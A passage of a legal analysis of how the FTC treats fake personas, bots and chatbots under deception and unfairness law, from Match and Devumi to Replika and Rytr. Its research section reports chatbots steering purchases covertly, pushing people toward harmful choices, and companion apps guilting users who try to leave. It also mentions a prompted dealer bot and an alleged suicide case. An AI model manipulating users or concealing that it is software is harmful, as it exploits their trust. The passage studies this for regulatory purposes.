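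Iconic Hearts and Rice asked the court to dismiss the case in early 2026. According to MLex's *Sendit messaging app moves to dismiss US FTC's COPPA lawsuit* (2026), they argued that the FTC had borrowed its allegations from the NGL case and had not pleaded facts showing that Sendit sent fabricated messages to children under 13 or knew it was collecting their data. Much of this concerns the complaint's separate claim under the children's online privacy rule, so a ruling might offer little guidance on fake messages in general. The case appears to have had no ruling or settlement by early December 2026.

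### Fakes the company tolerated

The FTC's case against Match Group, filed in September 2019, concerned fake accounts created by people outside the company. Free users of Match.com could learn that someone had contacted them but had to subscribe to reply. Match emailed them advertisements with lines such as "You caught his eye". The FTC alleged that many of the advertised contacts came from accounts Match had already flagged as probable scammers. Match allegedly withheld the scammers' messages from paying members while it checked them for fraud, but kept using them to sell subscriptions to free users. Between June 2016 and May 2018, by the FTC's count, people bought nearly 500,000 subscriptions within a day of receiving an advertisement prompted by one of these messages.

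The agency alleged that the advertisements were deceptive and that exposing new subscribers to fraud was unfair. In March 2022 Judge Ed Kinkeade, of the federal district court in Dallas, dismissed both counts under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. That law generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information someone else provided. Kinkeade held that it applied because the claims depended on content from Match's users.

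The FTC's best reply was that Match had written the advertisements itself, knowing about the fake admirers behind them. Another court could accept that argument, since a district court's ruling does not bind other judges. In this case, however, the court dismissed the counts about fake admirers. The FTC pursued its charges about a misleading guarantee, difficult cancellation and the lockout of customers who disputed their bills, and Match settled those in August 2025 for $14 million.

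The ruling offers much less to a company like JDI or NGL. Section 230 covers information provided by someone else, but a dating site that creates fake profiles of women provides that information itself. A company may therefore be safer leaving strangers' bots on its service than running its own, even if both bring in the same number of subscriptions.

### Fakes for sale

Devumi sold fake followers, views and likes to people who wanted to look popular on Twitter, YouTube, LinkedIn and other sites. Its customers knew what they were buying, but the fake followers misled people who later looked at the accounts and took the followers for a real audience. Those people had no dealings with Devumi. In its October 2019 complaint, the FTC said the buyers included actors, athletes, law firm partners and investment professionals, and counted more than 58,000 orders for Twitter followers.

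Because Devumi had not deceived its own customers, the FTC charged it with supplying the "means and instrumentalities" of deception. Law firm Montgomery McCracken's note *FTC Signals Intent to Focus on Use of Social Media Bots* explains that Devumi's customers used these tools "to exaggerate and misrepresent their social media influence". Devumi and its chief executive settled. The court order banned them from the business and imposed a $2.5 million judgment, which the FTC agreed to suspend once the chief executive paid $250,000. A later FTC rule on fake reviews also covers some sales of fake followers.

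Devumi is the only one of the six cases in which the deceived consumers did not have to pay the defendant. It comes closest to a general case against social media bots, but a follower count is still a specific claim about popularity. The FTC did not argue that an account breaks the law merely because it is not disclosed as automated.

### The 2020 report to Congress

The Devumi settlement drew the attention of the Senate Appropriations Committee, which in December 2019 told the FTC to report on social media bots in advertising, including how their use "might constitute a deceptive practice". The FTC sent the report in July 2020, after a 4–0 vote in which Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter did not take part.

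The report described an open market where bots were cheap, easy to buy and effective, and said platforms still struggled to detect them. Montgomery McCracken quotes the FTC as saying that the use of bots in social media is "squarely within" its authority. The FTC's own announcement was more guarded about particular cases, saying that the ban on unfair and deceptive practices can apply "depending on the specific facts".

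These positions are compatible because the FTC can have authority over a company's bots and still have to prove deception case by case. A bot that inflates a singer's following before a promoter books her is a plausible target, but an automated account that posts the weather under a woman's name probably is not, unless the name helps to sell something. The report did not specify which commercial bots would be illegal as a class. According to Next TV's *FTC Reports on Social Media Bots in Online Ads*, it had no conclusion and ended with a promise that staff would keep looking for cases.

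In a separate statement, Commissioner Rohit Chopra went further, arguing that the ban on deception covers anyone operating for profit, so the FTC might have jurisdiction over a business that sells covert manipulation aimed at "a commercial competitor or political opponent". The agency could then act against some political bots by pursuing the firms that supply them, even when the messages sell nothing. This is an attractive way around the commercial limits of Section 5, but none of the six cases tests it, and a defendant in a political case would have a much stronger free-speech defense than Devumi had.

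MediaPost's *FTC's Chopra Says Congress May Need To Revisit Tech Companies' 'Privileges'* reported that Chopra also suggested Congress might need "to reassess the special privileges afforded to tech platforms". Less than two years later, the Match ruling showed how much one of those legal protections could limit the FTC.

### What the cases have in common

The table shows how each set of fakes figured in the FTC's case. Except in Match, the outcomes also cover the other charges in the case.

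| Case | Fakes | Charge over the fakes | What the fakes helped to sell or misrepresent | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JDI Dating (2014) | Computer-generated profiles | Deception | Paid memberships | Settled, $616,165 |
| Ashley Madison (2016) | Profiles created by staff | Deception | Paid conversations | Settled, about $1.7 million paid |
| Match (2019) | Scammers' accounts | Deception and unfairness | Subscriptions | Both counts dismissed; other charges settled for $14 million |
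| Devumi (2019) | Followers, views and likes | Supplying the means of deception | Popularity | Settled, $2.5 million judgment, mostly suspended |
| NGL (2024) | Automated messages | Deception | Subscriptions to identify senders | Settled, $5 million |
| Sendit (2025) | Messages written by the company | Deception, and unfairness toward minors | Subscriptions to identify senders | No ruling yet |

In every case, the FTC tied the fake person to a purchase or to another misrepresentation, and in most cases to both. No case rested on non-disclosure alone. The case against JDI involved "undisclosed" Virtual Cupids, but JDI had also given these invented people names, hometowns and a romantic interest in the user.

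These cases also depended less on automation than on misrepresentations about who was writing and why. The FTC accused NGL of representing that messages came from users' friends. Software made that claim easier to repeat, but it would have been just as false if an employee had typed each message, as Ashley Madison's staff did.

This limits how much the cases help against a bot like Emma, whose customers got the service plan they paid for. An NGL subscriber paid to identify a friend who did not exist, so the fake defeated the purpose of the purchase. To win a case over Emma, the FTC would have to persuade a court that being software is itself a material fact, which it did not need to prove in any of the six cases. *Colgate-Palmolive* supports that argument better than any of these settlements.

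The lack of such a case does not show that the FTC would lose one, because the agency also chooses cases for the remedies available. A first violation of Section 5 carries no civil penalty, and in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court stopped the agency from obtaining refunds through the provision it had usually relied on. Violations of ROSCA and the children's privacy rule carry penalties. In the Sendit case, the Justice Department is seeking up to $53,088 for each violation of the privacy rule. The FTC therefore has much more to gain from suing a company that combines fake people with hidden subscription charges than from suing one that leaves a helpful chatbot unlabelled.

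### How much the settlements count

The FTC can file a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that someone is breaking the law. If the company settles, the FTC does not have to prove its allegations, and the judge who approves the order does not decide whether Section 5 covers the conduct. A company may settle because it agrees with the FTC, because a trial would cost more, or because, like Ashley Madison's operator, it cannot pay the full penalty. The order binds only the parties it names, so NGL's promise not to misrepresent who sends its messages does not bind other apps.

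In *United States v. du Pont* (1961), an antitrust case, the Supreme Court said that negotiated decrees arise in circumstances so different from a trial that parties cannot persuasively cite them in litigation. In the Wyndham data security case, the Third Circuit similarly thought that FTC consent orders, in which companies admit no liability, had been of little use to the hotel company in working out what Section 5 required. But it accepted that a business could learn from the FTC's earlier complaints what kinds of conduct the agency considered illegal.

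A dating site that invents women to sell memberships can expect the FTC to act against it. The commissioners voted unanimously against NGL and, under different leadership, against Sendit. Hartzog and Solove were right that lawyers read settlements as if they were precedent. But a company that refuses to settle can still contest every legal point from the beginning, and the agency can reverse its decisions. In December 2025 it set aside its order against Rytr, an AI writing service (DiResta, 2026, *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*).

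There appears to be no 2026 FTC case about a chatbot posing as a person. The cases in DiResta's August survey concern companies' claims about their AI products, such as the accuracy of a tool for detecting AI-written text or the income a buyer could expect. One defendant, Air AI, sold conversational AI to small businesses. The FTC charged it with making false promises about earnings and refunds and unsupported claims about performance, and the proposed order includes an $18 million judgment. In DiResta's account, the FTC did not charge Air AI with failing to tell people they were conversing with software.

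## When a bot or chatbot is an unfair practice

Deception law is of little use to the FTC once a bot discloses that it is a bot. A chatbot can make that disclosure and still, without making false statements, persuade a lonely man to buy a subscription he will regret. A bot can also injure people who never interacted with it. To act against either harm, the FTC has to prove under 15 U.S.C. § 45(n) that the injury is substantial, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid it, and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh it.

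The FTC does not have to prove a false statement or a bad motive to show that a practice is unfair. In *The Luring Test*, guidance he wrote as an FTC staff lawyer, Atleson warned companies against using chatbots to steer people, "deliberately or not", into harmful decisions about money, health or housing. He wrote that manipulation can be unfair or deceptive when it causes people to act against their own goals. But staff guidance is not binding, and the statute also requires a substantial injury. Someone who chats for ten minutes after he meant to go to bed has acted against his goals, but no court would consider that a substantial injury.

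### Substantial injury

The injury in an unfairness case is usually financial. It can also include unwarranted risks to health and safety, according to *Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025), a study of how the test would apply to lending algorithms. The paper adds that existing guidance does not settle what "substantial" injury means when an algorithm makes the decision.

In its 1980 letter on unfairness, the FTC took the position that a small harm to a large number of people can be a substantial injury. It later brought a case against the pest control company Orkin, which had sold termite contracts with an annual fee it promised not to raise. In 1980 Orkin raised the fee for about 207,000 customers, and the increases brought in more than $7 million over four years, or roughly $34 a customer. The Eleventh Circuit upheld the FTC's finding of unfairness in 1988. The case rested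 on the broken contracts, and the FTC did not need to show that Orkin had deceived anyone.

This way of counting suits bots because one bot can talk to many people. If a sales bot talks to a million customers a year and costs one in fifty of them $40, it causes $800,000 of injury a year.

A company's practice can be unfair even if the company is not the only cause of the injury. Neovi ran Qchex, a website where people could create checks by typing in a bank account number. Neovi did little to confirm that the account belonged to the user, and criminals used the site to draw checks on strangers' accounts. Over six years, users drew more than $400 million in checks through Qchex accounts that the company later froze for fraud. Neovi argued that the criminals had caused the injury. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that Neovi had also caused it by running a system that it had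 reason to know criminals were using on this scale.

The Third Circuit reasoned similarly about carelessness in the Wyndham case. Hackers had broken into the hotel company's computers three times and, according to the FTC, had stolen the payment details of more than 619,000 customers and run up at least $10.6 million in fraudulent charges. Wyndham objected that it was itself a victim. The court held that a company can be liable for injuries it could foresee, even if someone else was the more immediate cause. This reasoning helps the FTC bring cases over language models, because a company that knows its chatbot sometimes encourages self-harm can foresee the injury even though its developers do not write each reply.

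The statute also covers practices that are "likely to cause" injury, so the FTC can act before anyone is hurt. How likely the injury must be is unclear. LabMD, a medical testing company, exposed a file with details of about 9,300 patients to users of a file-sharing network. An FTC administrative law judge dismissed the FTC's case in 2015 because the agency's lawyers had shown only that harm was possible. The commissioners reversed him in 2016. They held that a significant risk is enough when the harm would be severe, and that exposing medical information injures patients even if no thief uses it. The Eleventh Circuit threw out the FTC's order in 2018 for a different reason. The order told LabMD to have reasonable security without saying what to do. An order telling a company to "stop manipulating users" would have the same defect.

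### Injury that people cannot reasonably avoid

People can reasonably avoid an injury if they have reason to expect it and a practical way to prevent it. Neovi's victims had neither, since most had presumably never heard of Qchex before money left their accounts. Neovi pointed out that banks often refunded the victims. The Ninth Circuit answered that getting a refund took time, trouble and sometimes money, so refunds did not make the injury avoidable.

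The FTC's spyware cases are just as clear, because people can't avoid software they don't know is on their computers. In 2004 the agency sued Seismic Entertainment, which exploited flaws in web browsers to install software that changed people's home pages and repeatedly showed them pop-up advertisements. Seismic then advertised a $30 program to fix the problem. In 2008 the FTC sued CyberSpy, whose customers could disguise its software as a photograph, email it to someone and secretly record everything that person typed. Federal judges issued orders against both companies early in each case.

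CyberSpy's customers knew what they were buying, and the people it injured had never dealt with it. An unfairness claim therefore answers part of Kaminski's objection that the FTC does not protect people such as a visitor to the consumer's house. If a household's voice chatbot recorded the visitor and its maker sold the recording, she could be in much the same position as CyberSpy's targets. The FTC would not need to show that the maker had told her anything false.

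The requirement that consumers could not reasonably avoid the harm is much harder to meet when a chatbot says that it is software, because users know what they are talking to and can close the window. According to Gillis and colleagues, a harm is not unfair if it results from a consumer's free and informed choice.

The FTC's best answer is in its 1980 letter, which treats an injury as unavoidable when the seller creates or exploits "an obstacle to the free exercise of consumer decisionmaking". One of its examples was a repairman who takes an appliance apart for inspection and refuses to reassemble it until the owner signs a service contract. Another was a seller who exerts undue influence over highly susceptible people by promoting fake cures to seriously ill cancer patients. The position of a child, or of someone in a suicidal crisis, is somewhat like that of the cancer patients. An adult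 who enjoys a chatbot's company and spends too much on it is in a very different position from the consumers in either example, though Hartzog was right that the adult's attachment may be real and that a company can exploit it.

Consumer finance law is better suited than Section 5 to chatbots that exploit their users' trust. It bans "abusive" practices, which Gillis and colleagues explain include taking unreasonable advantage of a customer's reasonable reliance on a company to act in the customer's interests. That describes a trusted chatbot that recommends whatever pays its owner most. Section 5 has no equivalent ban, so the FTC must challenge the same conduct under a test based on the assumption that informed adults can look after themselves.

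### Weighing the benefits of an undisclosed Emma

A new set of figures for Emma, the invented sales chatbot from the deception example, illustrates the weighing. Suppose the company saves $250,000 a year by using Emma in place of staff. Because customers think Emma is a person, 2,000 of them buy a $60 service plan they would otherwise have turned down. These customers seldom need service, so the plan is worth only $20 to each of them. Each loses $40, for a total injury of $80,000.

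Some customers benefit from not knowing that they are dealing with a bot. Suppose another 1,000 people would each gain $30 from the plan but would refuse advice from software. A label reading "AI assistant" would prevent those sales and eliminate $30,000 of benefit. The injury exceeds that amount by $50,000, so the benefits do not justify the practice.

The company's $250,000 in savings does not count as a benefit of hiding what Emma is, because a labelled Emma answers the same questions at the same cost. If the label led some customers to insist on a person, the cost of those extra conversations would count, to the extent that the company passed it on in higher prices. If that amount were 5 percent of the savings, or $12,500, the benefits of silence would rise to $42,500, still well short of $80,000.

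Which savings count depends on how the FTC describes the practice. If the practice is selling through a chatbot, all the savings count and Emma is probably lawful. If it is passing off a chatbot as a member of staff, almost none of them do. Past cases support the narrower description. In *International Harvester*, the FTC compared the tractor injuries with the cost of a warning, and did not count the tractors' overall value to farmers. In *Wyndham*, the Third Circuit described weighing the expected harm from weak security against the cost of improving it, not against the value of a hotel room.

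The result also depends on how much the plan is worth to buyers. If it is worth $50 to each buyer, the injury falls to $20,000, less than the $30,000 that disclosure would destroy, and hiding Emma's identity is no longer unfair. The break-even value is $45. A real case would depend on evidence such as how much service buyers used, and the two sides' economists would disagree about it. The FTC could avoid this dispute by charging deception instead.

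Suppose the company clearly labels Emma as a chatbot, and it still sells 2,000 unwanted plans by being good at conversation. The injury is again $80,000, and it is hard to think of a benefit that depends on selling people plans they don't need. But the buyers knew the price, the terms and what they were talking to, and the company will argue that they could have said no. The FTC would need to show how Emma persuaded them. It would probably lose if Emma was merely charming, but it could argue undue influence if Emma found out which customers had newborn babies and kept bringing up contaminated water until they bought.

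### Public policy as supporting evidence

The FTC can also cite laws against similar conduct, such as California's bot law and newer laws about children, although § 45(n) gives public policy only a supporting role. MLex (2026) reported in June that at least seven states had enacted specific restrictions on how chatbots interact with minors. Such laws make it easier to argue that a danger is well known, but they don't prove that a particular chatbot injured anyone.

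In LabMD, the Eleventh Circuit wrote that the FTC must ground unfairness in a well-established public policy from the Constitution, a statute or the common law. That requirement is hard to reconcile with the FTC Act, which treats policy as optional evidence, and other courts may not follow it. In Florida, Georgia and Alabama, which the Eleventh Circuit covers, the FTC would still be wise to name a source for the policy. For a manipulative chatbot, the obvious source is the contract doctrine of undue influence, which allows a court to set aside a bargain that one person obtained by unfairly exploiting another's trust.

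### How well chatbots steer people

In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) asked participants to choose between two products after talking to a shopping assistant. The researchers told the assistant, GPT-4, to find out what each person wanted and subtly push one of the products without lying. They varied which product it pushed, and estimate that about 36 percent of participants would have chosen the other product if the assistant had pushed it. Participants also rated the product it pushed 19 percent more attractive.

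About 39 percent of participants did not notice any attempt to steer them. If they had been real customers, the FTC might have called this deception under the policy on undisclosed steering that it proposed in July 2026. The participants who did notice are more relevant to unfairness, because the assistant still had a significant, though smaller, effect on their choices. If knowing about the pressure does not protect people from it, a company has a weaker argument that they could reasonably have avoided it.

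The experiment does not show injury, because the choice was hypothetical and a person whom an assistant nudges from one acceptable product to another may have lost nothing. Sabour and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring harm in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. They gave 233 people scenarios in which some options were worse for them than others. Some people talked to a neutral chatbot and others to one with a hidden aim of leading them to a bad choice. In financial scenarios, 62 percent of those with the manipulative chatbot moved toward a harmful option, compared with 36 percent of those with the neutral one. In emotional scenarios, such as how to resolve a conflict, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. A third chatbot, which used a list of explicit psychological tactics, was no more effective than the one that only had the hidden aim, so banning a list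 of tactics may achieve little.

These studies used chatbots that researchers had instructed to manipulate people. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas and colleagues (2025) instead examined how commercial products responded to 1,200 farewells from users. They studied six popular companion apps, including Replika and Character.AI. In roughly two cases out of five, the chatbot replied with some form of emotional pressure. Some replies made the user feel guilty for leaving, others tempted the user to stay with a secret or a selfie, and a few role-played grabbing the user by the arm. One of the six apps, a wellness product called Flourish, did none of this.

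The researchers then reproduced these tactics in experiments with about 3,300 American adults. The manipulative farewells increased engagement after goodbye by as much as fourteen times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment, which weakens the defense that longer conversations benefit users. However, the participants were chatting for an experiment and had no long relationship with the bot. A fourteenfold increase can also still be a short time when most people would otherwise have left at once.

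The same tactics made people more likely to say they would quit the app. A company could argue from this finding that users avoid the injury by leaving. But clingy and coercive messages put people off most, so a company that hints at a secret instead can keep users longer with less risk of losing them.

There is less evidence about the effects of months of use. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) followed 981 people for four weeks. Those who used a chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. The researchers randomly assigned the kind of chatbot and conversation but not how long participants talked, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al.) found that talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as well as talking to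 a person. Even the advocacy group Public Citizen (2026), which considers these products high-risk, describes the evidence on loneliness as mixed.

### The Replika complaint and the FTC's inquiry

On January 28, 2025, three advocacy groups asked the FTC to apply Section 5 to Replika, a companion chatbot. Chow (2025) reported in *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint* that the groups alleged deceptive marketing aimed at vulnerable people. Encode, one of the three, described Replika as "engineered to exploit users for their time, money, and personal data" and said the complaint alleged both deceptive and unfair practices.

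The groups' case is strongest on advertising. According to Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People's Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* (2025), Replika's owner, Luka, promised therapeutic benefits with no clinical evidence and misstated scientific research. Luka also allegedly ran testimonials from users who did not exist, attaching real people's social media handles to make them look authentic. If the FTC could prove this, it would have an ordinary deception case without needing a theory specific to chatbots.

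The complaint's second argument, that Replika's humanlike design deceives users into unhealthy attachments, is weaker because an adult who downloads an app advertised as an AI companion knows it is AI. The same facts better support an unfairness claim. The groups allege harm to users' mental health, finances and social lives, especially among young and neurodivergent people, and say the app remains popular with teenagers despite its age check. To win on unfairness, the FTC would have to separate the harm the design causes from the loneliness that led people to download the app.

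The FTC has no duty to act on the groups' request for an investigation, and it appears to have taken no public action against Luka by early December 2026. It does sometimes bring a case after such a request. The children's advocacy group Fairplay (2023) argued that marketing NGL's anonymous messaging app to minors was unfair, and the FTC brought an unfairness count over the same conduct nine months later. In June 2025, the Consumer Federation of America (2025) and a coalition of other groups asked for action against Character.AI and Meta over mental health chatbots, which they accused of practicing medicine without a license.

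In September 2025 the FTC opened its own inquiry. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about their chatbots that act as companions. It did not send an order to Luka. The commissioners voted 3–0 to issue the orders under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which allows the agency to study an industry without a specific law enforcement purpose. The FTC asked how the companies make money from engagement, how they develop and approve characters, how they test for harm before and after release, and what they tell users and parents about the risks.

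The answers could supply much of the evidence for an unfairness case. Test results would show what injuries a company could foresee, and revenue figures would show what it gained from keeping people talking. *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (2025) begins with the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whom ChatGPT had allegedly advised on his noose. Meador called chatbots "products like any other" and said the FTC should not hesitate to act if later investigations found violations.

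The inquiry appears to have produced no report so far. In June 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex that he expected to publish one "sometime next year", which would be faster than the five years or so these studies usually take. He wanted to understand the market before suing anyone in it. He also said that the companies' answers would help the FTC learn what consumers expect and judge whether the companies' claims were false, which is how a lawyer prepares a deception case. Ferguson named unfairness among the powers he would use, but he stressed that his AI cases had avoided novel legal theories. A case against a chatbot that openly manipulates adults would need a novel theory.

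The FTC has since moved faster on a separate investigation, which CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reported at the end of September 2026. Curi's (2026) *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* reports that on October 14 the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI document demands of more than 50 pages each. These demands can lead to litigation, unlike the 2025 orders, which were for a study. They mainly concern security incidents and safeguards, although the FTC also asked for marketing materials and privacy policies. Curi's account does not suggest that companion chatbots are the target.

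Character Technologies, one recipient of the 2025 orders, is in bankruptcy and may no longer exist in its present form when the report comes out. Forty state attorneys general have asked for any sale to include protections for children and for users' private conversations, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

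### Whether emotional harm counts

The biggest obstacle to a case about manipulation is the FTC's concession in its 1980 letter that emotional impact and other subjective harms "will not ordinarily make a practice unfair". The FTC gave the example of an advertisement that offends some viewers' tastes or social beliefs. A Senate committee repeated the point in its report on the 1994 amendment that put the unfairness test into the statute, so a company could argue that Congress adopted the limit along with the test.

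The FTC's troubles in the 1970s showed why this limit makes sense. If lost autonomy were an injury by itself, the FTC could act against whichever forms of persuasion its current leaders disliked, because almost any successful product affects people's feelings. Television writers end episodes on cliffhangers to make people watch the next one, and a chatbot that offers to tell a secret just as the user is leaving does much the same.

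Often, though, the FTC would not need to rely on emotional harm, because manipulation also costs people money. Suppose a companion app's chatbot pleads with users when they try to cancel, and 100,000 of them each pay for two extra months at $10 a month as a result. Together they lose $2 million. The FTC would still have to show that users could not reasonably have ignored the pleas, but it could easily show that financial loss is a kind of injury the law recognizes.

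Risks to health and safety also count as substantial injury, and suicide and self-harm clearly qualify. MLex reported at least 20 wrongful-death suits against AI companies by June 2026. The FTC would have trouble proving causation, because people in distress are more likely to seek out a companion chatbot. Companies also have evidence that chatbots have saved lives. Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 3 percent said that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide.

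That figure is self-reported, and even if it is right, it does not justify every feature of the product. As with Emma's labour savings, the FTC should count only the benefits that a safer design would eliminate. A companion that doesn't make users feel guilty for leaving can still comfort them, and Flourish shows that a company can offer one. The 3 percent would matter much more if the FTC tried to ban companion chatbots than it does in a case about how they respond when users try to leave.

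Privacy cases go further, because they treat some intangible harms as injuries in themselves. DesignerWare sold software that rental companies used to photograph people through the webcams of rented computers, sometimes while they were undressed. In its 2012 complaint, the FTC alleged that this harmed people partly by disturbing the peaceful enjoyment of their homes. DesignerWare settled, so no court tested the argument. A federal judge in Idaho accepted in 2024 that an invasion of privacy could be a substantial injury, in the FTC's case against Kochava, a company that sells location data. But when the Eleventh Circuit suspended the LabMD order in 2016, it doubted that the statute covers intangible harms of that kind. Privacy is also a long-established legal right that people can sue over, unlike freedom from a persuasive chatbot.

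The FTC has used its unfairness authority most broadly to protect children. In 2022 it charged Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, with unfairly leaving voice and text chat on by default for children and teenagers, exposing them to bullying, threats and talk of suicide. The NGL case included a similar count two years later. Ferguson, who was then a commissioner and now leads the FTC, supported that case but wrote that marketing anonymous messaging apps to teenagers is not always unfair. Both companies settled. Still, Ferguson has supported an unfairness charge in which much of the injury was emotional, at least where the victims were minors and the company knew about the danger.

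Lost autonomy alone is a much weaker basis for an unfairness claim. It is close to the "unethical or unscrupulous" factor that the FTC gave up in 1980, and an adult who knows he is talking to software has at least some means of avoiding it. A claim on behalf of adults would probably need proof that a particular tactic cost them money or damaged their health. The companies may already have that proof, because app developers routinely show different versions of a message to different users and compare the results. If a company tested a guilt-inducing farewell against a neutral one and recorded subscription renewals as well as time spent in the app, the FTC could see how many extra renewals the guilt produced.

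## Who is liable for what a bot says

Several companies can be involved in one bot. The water-filter company that puts Emma on its website is the deployer. A different company, the developer, probably built the language model that writes her replies, and a third may run the app or site where customers talk to her. Section 5 makes the deployer responsible for nearly everything Emma tells customers. To hold the other companies liable, the FTC usually has to show that they knew about the deception or helped create it.

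### The deployer

Hartzog asked in 2015 how automated an agent must be before its designers should no longer be liable for it. His example was a bot that makes random purchases online and ends up buying drugs. For a company that sells through a bot, the law on door-to-door selling suggests an answer. In *Standard Distributors v. FTC* (1954), an encyclopedia seller argued that it had tried to stop its salesmen from misleading people. The Second Circuit held the company responsible despite its failed efforts to control the salesmen, because they had at least apparent authority to speak for it.

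The rule suits a chatbot even better than a salesman, because a salesman may lie to earn a commission for himself, while all the money from Emma's sales goes to the company. The FTC also does not have to prove intent, so it need not find out who, if anyone, decided that Emma should claim to work in Denver.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim in British Columbia, the airline's chatbot had told a grieving customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. Another page of the airline's website said that he could not. The tribunal understood Air Canada to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. It rejected that argument and saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a website against another. The tribunal applied Canadian negligence law, and its decision does not bind the FTC, but an American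 company would struggle to make the same argument more convincing.

A contract can require the developer to cover the deployer's losses, but the deployer still has to answer to the FTC.

A business is not liable for every false statement its chatbot makes. In December 2023, a man instructed a California car dealer's chatbot to agree with whatever a customer said, then got it to accept an offer of one dollar for an SUV. The bot's statement about the price was false, but the only person who received it had prompted it himself, and no reasonable consumer would have believed it.

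### When executives pay

Executives can be liable alongside their company. Under the test the Seventh Circuit adopted in *FTC v. Amy Travel Service* (1989), a court can issue an order against an individual who took part in the deception or had authority to control it. To make that person pay, the FTC must also prove that they knew of the deception, were recklessly indifferent to the truth, or suspected fraud and deliberately avoided finding out.

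Kristy Ross was a vice president of a company whose advertisements falsely warned people that their computers were infected. She argued that the FTC should have to prove more than this to hold an individual liable. The Fourth Circuit disagreed in 2014 and upheld a judgment of about $163 million against her. The Supreme Court's *AMG* decision has since barred the FTC from obtaining money the way it did in her case, but the test for individual liability still applies.

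Suppose the head of the water-filter company approved Emma's name and photograph but never learned that she claimed to be in Denver. A court could still order him to stop, because he had authority over the website. He might also have to pay if he had seen customers' complaints about Emma or told his staff to stop sending him transcripts. The FTC still regularly names individuals. On October 2, 2026, it sued a contact lens retailer and its owner over advertised prices, according to the *Wiley Consumer Protection Download* (2026).

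### Supplying the means

The FTC reaches companies further up the supply chain mainly through its theory of means and instrumentalities, under which a company violates Section 5 by giving others the tools to deceive. The idea is almost as old as the agency. In *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery* (1922), a manufacturer sold underwear with labels that greatly overstated its wool content. Shops generally knew this, but their customers did not, and the Supreme Court held the manufacturer responsible for deceiving those customers even though it had never dealt with them.

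The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, which ended the Rytr case, lists at least three situations in which the theory may apply. A supplier may give sellers deceptive marketing material, as Winsted did with its labels. It may sell something inherently deceptive, such as Devumi's fake followers. Or it may know, or have reason to know, that a particular customer will use an otherwise lawful product to violate Section 5.

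A general-purpose language model fits none of these descriptions easily. People use it to write both honest and fraudulent letters, and its developer seldom knows which kind a given customer is writing. The argument for holding the developer liable anyway is that it can stop a misuse for all users at once, while the FTC would have to pursue thousands of anonymous users one at a time. But a developer liable for every lie would need to monitor what all its users write or remove features that most of them use honestly. Rytr, a small company that sells an AI writing service, became the test of how far this theory of liability extends.

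### The Rytr case

Rytr's software could write many kinds of text for subscribers, including a "Testimonial & Review" based on a few words from the user. In a complaint published on September 25, 2024, the FTC alleged that these reviews included specific details the user had never entered. In one example, a prompt about dog shampoo produced a review in which a delighted owner said their dog smelled better and shed less.

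Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation* reports that some subscribers used Rytr's review-generating tool to produce tens of thousands of reviews, in some cases within one month. The FTC concluded that the tool's "likely only use" was to produce fake reviews. It charged Rytr with providing the means of deception and, separately, with an unfair practice. Rytr settled and agreed not to offer any service for generating reviews or testimonials, but it could keep the rest of its writing service.

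Commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissented. Ferguson wrote that, under the majority's theory, the makers of pencils, typewriters, smartphones and billboards would be equally at fault, since someone will use each of them for a false advertisement. He thought banning a tool because a user might commit fraud with it was contrary to precedent, and warned of "strangling a potentially revolutionary technology in its cradle". The outgoing majority approved the final order over both dissents on December 16, 2024.

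A year later Ferguson was chairman. Under President Trump's AI Action Plan, the FTC had to review its past orders and seek to undo any that unduly burdened AI innovation. In December 2025 Ferguson and Mark Meador, the only commissioners named on the new order, set the Rytr settlement aside. Parker Poe's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider* (2025) describes this as the first FTC action to rely expressly on the plan.

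The two commissioners rejected the settlement mainly because they thought the original complaint did not describe a violation. Rytr had supplied no deceptive marketing material, and its tool was not inherently deceptive, because an honest customer could use it to get a first draft and then edit it. Although the complaint mentioned users who generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, it did not allege that Rytr knew or should have known that these users were deceiving anyone, or even that any review had been published. The commissioners also found the unfairness count inadequate, because the complaint had not shown a likely injury and had dismissed the tool's benefits without evidence.

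The order's best point is the lack of evidence that fake reviews were published. The FTC had barred Rytr from generating reviews without identifying one consumer who had read a fake one written by its software. The pencil comparison is weaker because a pencil does not add details to a review. If the software makes up facts about a purchase, such as a dog that sheds less, it has written part of the lie itself. The volume of reviews was also better evidence than the commissioners allowed. No one honestly reviews ten thousand purchases in a month, and a company whose records show a subscriber generating that many has some reason to ask what they are for. A complaint that traced those reviews to a shopping site might have satisfied even Ferguson's test.

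### What is left of developer liability

The order reflects what two commissioners think the law requires. Rytr had agreed to the outcome, so nobody argued the other side, and neither the courts nor a future FTC majority has to follow it. The order is still a guide to how the present FTC reads the law, and under that reading developers can be liable in several ways.

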